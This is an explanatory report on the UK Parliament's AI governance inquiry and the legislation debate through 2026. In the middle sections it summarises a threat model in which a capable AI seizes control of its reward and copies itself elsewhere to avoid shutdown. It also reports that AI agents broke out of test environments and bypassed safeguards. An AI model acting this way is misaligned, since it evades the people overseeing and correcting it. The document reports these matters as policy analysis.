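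The two groups had different decisions in mind. Doctors can test a diagnostic tool on patients whose condition they later confirm, and a patient generally wants the right diagnosis more than an explanation of how the software reached it. But even a very accurate fraud model will flag some honest claimants, and those who lose a benefit as a result need to know what the model got wrong so they can correct it.

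The Home Office and DWP also objected that disclosure would help people cheat. Public Law Project replied that nobody can change a fixed characteristic such as race or disability to suit an algorithm. It also cited legal scholars who argue that to cheat a system, people generally need to know how it combines its criteria as well as what the criteria are. Departments could therefore often publish the criteria safely, but in the charity's experience they refused without considering whether the particular information would help anyone cheat.

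Public Law Project's own main proposal is more vulnerable to the objection. The charity wanted the Government to consider publishing "executable versions" of its algorithms, which anyone could run with different details to see how the result changed. A claimant might discover that a higher income would have led to a different decision. But a fraudster could keep changing the details until a false claim passed, and would learn from the results how the system combined its criteria. The charity did allow for limited exemptions from publication, to be decided by the body in charge of the register rather than by the department. That body would probably have to grant them often for fraud models.

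BCS put more weight on records that a regulator could inspect. It said organisations should log what their systems produce, in a standard format, so that an auditor could confirm or refute a claim of bias. They should also check the quality of real data, since a system that passes its tests on clean data may fail when entries are missing or wrong. BCS acknowledged that the logs might create a privacy problem if they contained personal data. It did not think review would work for systems that learn from live data, have serious consequences for people and reach their results in ways that are difficult to uncover. Although BCS supported light-touch regulation, it thought the priority for these systems was to prevent their use for decisions about people.

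An explanation is of little use to people who cannot get a mistake corrected. Five of the parents whom Edwards and colleagues interviewed had made six formal requests to see the data that the police, schools or social services held about them. One parent received no answer, and the others got incomplete files after delays of nine months to more than two years. Five parents are too few to show how common these failures are, but the researchers noted that the ICO had criticised many public bodies for similar ones.

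Public Law Project considered a specialist regulator and complaints forum for government AI, but participants in its discussions feared that the people affected would find it hard to use. It proposed instead that each system have its own remedy built in. If a department used an algorithm to help decide to suspend someone's benefits, it would have to tell them so at the time and offer a dedicated complaints procedure.

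## What did the questions leave out, and what became of them?

The deadline for written evidence was 25 November 2022. On 30 November the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, to the public. When Greg Clark opened the first hearing on 25 January 2023, he said he had asked ChatGPT to write three questions for a select committee inquiry into regulating AI. It produced one about ethics and transparency, one about employment and the economy, and one about balancing innovation with protection from harm. Clark saw an "uncanny resemblance" to the Committee's own questions, and its clerks thought ChatGPT had probably found the terms of reference, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

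The clerks were almost certainly wrong, because ChatGPT could not then search the web and had learned mainly from text written before the inquiry began. The resemblance was also weaker than Clark suggested, since none of the six questions mentioned employment. By August 2023, employment was one of twelve "challenges of AI governance" that the Committee wanted the Government to address, and about half the others were also missing from the questions. Some of this change was due to ChatGPT, but several people who sent written evidence had already raised issues that the Committee had not asked about.

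### General-purpose models and extreme risks

Haydn Belfield and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI developers were concentrating on "large, costly, wide-capability foundation models". A company trains such a model once, and it or its customers then adapt the model to particular tasks. The group's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, were both older than ChatGPT.

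These models were awkward for the Government's context-based approach, because a foundation model has no sector until someone adapts it, and a fault in it can spread to products in many sectors. The medical, financial and equality regulators might then each find the same fault separately, with none having power over the company that could fix it. Belfield and colleagues still thought the UK's approach could let the country "act as a bridge between different systems" internationally.

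Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote about threats to national and international security. They suggested that AI could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons, cause a conflict to escalate by accident, or undermine nuclear deterrence. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises their recommendations, which were fairly cautious. The pair asked the Government to support regulators with outside expertise that could find gaps in the rules, and to work with other countries on shared risks. They also asked it to consider that extreme risks might need "more cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation" as AI became more capable. Anticipatory regulation, which acts before harm appears, was at odds with the July plan's focus on identifiable risks.

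The Committee gave its first hearing to Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who had sent the most alarming submission. Cohen, a doctoral student, based his argument on the way developers train some AI systems, by rewarding the behaviour they want. A dog that learns tricks for treats obeys because it has no other way to get them. If it finds the treat cupboard, it no longer needs its trainer, and a bear would take the treats by force. Cohen thought that a system much more capable than people, planning far ahead to obtain its reward, would likewise do best by seizing control of the reward. It would then use all the energy it could to keep that control, leaving none for human beings. Tests on a weaker system would reveal little about this, because a weaker system can get its reward only by doing what people want.

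Cohen proposed rules only for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world", which would leave companies free to build systems that just make predictions or imitate people. Lawmakers would not have to agree on a definition of AI, and regulators could judge an algorithm's design without understanding the model it produced. The proposal was unusually precise, but the boundary has become harder to draw because developers have since turned language models, which begin as predictors of text, into agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

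Osborne, a professor of machine learning, also considered the danger realistic, though not immediate. He pointed out that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a sticking plaster. He was more worried about competition between the United States and China, and between technology companies that seemed willing to drop their safeguards to keep up with each other. He hoped governments could agree on controls like those on nuclear weapons.

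Several MPs were sceptical. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, called Cohen's scenario unrealistic and asked why people could not just pull the plug. Cohen replied that a much cleverer system would avoid raising suspicion until it had copied itself to another machine. Aaron Bell, also a Conservative, compared the fear to earlier worries that the particle accelerator at CERN might destroy the universe, and doubted that every country would obey global rules. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars that was labelled "geopolitical dominance" but would kill everyone. No country would race to press it, he argued, if they all knew what it did. This assumes agreement about what the button does, and Cohen and the MPs disagreed about that. Cohen gave only a small chance that such AI would arrive within five years and said it might take another sixty.

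The Committee included an "existential challenge" in its interim report, but worded it conditionally: if AI might threaten human life, governance had to protect national security. It cited the Government's view that such risks were "high impact but low probability", and a warning from Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, that talk of them crowded out discussion of everything else. The Committee doubted that anyone could enforce a pause in AI development, and noted that leading companies sometimes favour regulation because it protects them from new competitors. It wrote that people should not think of AI as creating machines capable of independent decisions.

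Later evidence has undermined that last judgement. In November 2026 another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents fall far short of the takeover Cohen described, but they involve systems acting outside the limits people had set for them.

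### How copyright entered the inquiry

The six questions did not mention copyright, although a government proposal had already made it contentious. Since 2014, British law has allowed researchers to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if the research is non-commercial. In June 2022 ministers proposed extending this exception to any purpose, which would have let companies train AI on books, music and pictures without permission.

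The Publishers Association, the Copyright Alliance and the Alliance for Intellectual Property all sent evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, chief executive of the trade body UK Music, made the industry's case in person in May 2023. He said that anyone who uses another person's work needs permission, but that developers were feeding copyrighted works into AI and might make money from the results without recognising where they came from. He and other witnesses wanted a licensing system. He said he had seen no evidence of AI companies asking the music industry for a licence to train on its works.

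Ministers withdrew their proposal in February 2023. The Library and Archives Copyright Alliance objected that this would stop the UK from benefiting from AI in its economy and research. Its evidence responded to the withdrawal, so it must have arrived well after the November deadline. The Alliance for Intellectual Property sent a second paper, which, judging by its reference number, also seems to have been late. Because the Committee kept accepting submissions, its written evidence includes views from before ChatGPT's release and from several months of the debate that followed.

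The Government next asked its Intellectual Property Office to develop a voluntary code with both industries, and said it might legislate if they could not agree. The Committee set out the competing interests in the interim report without choosing between them.

The Committee's original questions did not fit complaints about copyright. Someone refused a loan knows about the refusal and can object to it, but a songwriter whose recordings help to train a model receives no decision and may never find out. The Committee had asked about explaining AI's use to the public, whereas transparency for the songwriter would mean a developer disclosing what it used for training.

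### From six questions to twelve challenges

The table compares the twelve challenges with the terms of reference and the launch notice of October 2022.

| Challenge in the interim report | Closest match in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Bias | The launch notice, though none of the six questions names it |
| Privacy | Indirectly, the question on the legal framework, which includes data protection law |
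| Misrepresentation, such as faked voices and videos | None |
| Access to data | None, unless "including for research" covers it |
| Access to compute, the computing power needed to build AI | None, unless "including for research" covers it |
| Black box: systems that cannot explain their results | The question on transparency and explanation |
| Open source: whether developers should publish their code | None |
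| Intellectual property and copyright | None |
| Liability | Partly, the questions on regulation and the legal framework |
| Employment | None |
| International coordination | The question on lessons from other countries |
| Existential risk | None |

The Committee's approach changed even on the subjects it kept. In 2022 it asked what the UK could learn from other countries, but by 2023 it wanted governments to draw up rules together. The July plan already had a principle on responsibility, but the Committee now asked whether a developer should be responsible for harm that others cause with its model. This question matters much more when thousands of businesses use the same model.

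Most of the new challenges concern the companies that build AI, while the original questions were mainly about the organisations that use it. Nigel Shadbolt warned that university researchers could fall behind because they could not afford enough computing power. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a law to give researchers access to large technology companies' data. Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes open licences, argued that publishing code would enable more people to develop AI. OpenAI had kept the details of its GPT-4 model secret, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that powerful models would eventually make it easy to cause great harm. The Committee also left the dispute over openness unresolved.

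ChatGPT made all this seem more urgent. Patrick Vallance, the Government's former chief scientific adviser, told MPs in May 2023 that large generative models had surprised even people close to the field, and that AI's effect on jobs could be as big as the industrial revolution's. At a Committee hearing on education, teachers discussed pupils' use of ChatGPT. The Committee opened its interim report with a paragraph written by the chatbot, to show that AI could now be used for almost anything but could not yet perfectly replace the usual writers.

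The Committee had devoted one of its original questions to how people can review or contest a decision, but none of the twelve challenges in its interim report is about this. In the six days of hearings before that report, it heard from technology companies, medical researchers, teachers, performers and the police, but not from any lender or anyone who ran the benefits system. The Government did keep contestability as one of the five principles in its AI white paper.

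The final report of May 2024 covered some of what the questions had left out. Whittaker's summary includes recommendations on the transparency and accuracy of algorithmic decisions and on disclosing the results of bias tests. The Committee also wanted every public body to use the algorithmic transparency standard. In January 2025 the Government replied that it was applying the compulsory standard to central departments and about 85 related public bodies, but it still only recommended the standard to the rest of the public sector, including local councils. Many of the parents who gave written evidence had been worried about councils analysing families' records.

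### Did the UK need legislation or better guidance?

In August 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee answered its own question about legislation by calling for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill". It wanted ministers to include the bill in that November's King's Speech, which would set out the Government's plans for new laws. At a minimum the bill would require regulators to have "due regard" to the white paper's principles. Ministers had already said they expected to introduce this duty when Parliament had time.

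The Committee's main argument was about timing. With a general election approaching, the Committee calculated that a new government was unlikely to pass a law before late 2025. By then businesses might already have adopted the EU's AI Act as their standard, even if British rules would have worked better. The proposed duty on regulators was modest, and would not have closed the gaps in people's rights or in the oversight of benefit decisions. The Committee did ask the Government to check whether any regulators needed more powers.

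Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, told senior MPs in July that the Government could probably do much of what was needed without legislation. The November speech included no AI bill. In its reply to the Committee on 16 November, the Government agreed with the twelve challenges but said it did not want to rush to legislate before it better understood AI's capabilities and risks, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*. It pointed to the international summit it had just hosted, its new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and a central team that would monitor AI risks. The law firm Bristows was unimpressed, noting in its *AI Governance Update* that much of the reply repeated earlier announcements.

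Ministers responded to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024 and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies developing highly capable general-purpose AI (*UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*). Computer Weekly reported that they accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems, but again refused to hurry. This was a concession, because ministers were now considering rules for the developers of AI as well as its users.

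The Committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, after Sunak had called the election. It still thought the sector-based approach was right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It said the next government should "stand ready to introduce new AI-specific legislation", as quoted by Wiggin. This was softer than its demand for a bill nine months earlier, but Parliament was about to dissolve and had no session left in which to pass one.

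Labour won the election, and its ministers replied on 10 January 2025. They agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). They also said they would give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The consultation was due in spring 2025, according to Whittaker.

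Ministers were therefore promising more than the Committee had just asked for, but only for a handful of companies. Existing regulators would still handle most uses of AI. The planned law was closer to what Whittlestone, Moulange and Cohen had wanted than to anything in the terms of reference, and it would not have helped people challenge decisions made about them.

The Government had not passed that law by late 2026. In the House of Lords on 4 June, Lord Holmes proposed an AI bill covering all sectors, and another peer wanted a committee of both Houses to examine legislation first (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the Government said this was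 not the right approach. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree how far any rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Ministers turned instead to an existing bill. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. In a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that within two weeks the Government had proposed a new clause that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, it could deliver part of what ministers promised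 in January 2025, although through a cyber security law.

In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found ten large gaps. There was no legal power to examine companies' models or stop dangerous activity, and no compulsory reporting of incidents. The committee also listed liability and redress, returning to the neglected question from 2022 of what people can do when AI harms them.

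On 7 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a separate British AI law. He told the BBC that it could cut the country off from the newest models, and that no one country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The risk is real if companies would rather withhold a model than comply with British rules, but the inspection powers the Government had proposed in October could carry the same risk. Nearly two years after ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary, the UK still had no such law for the most powerful models.
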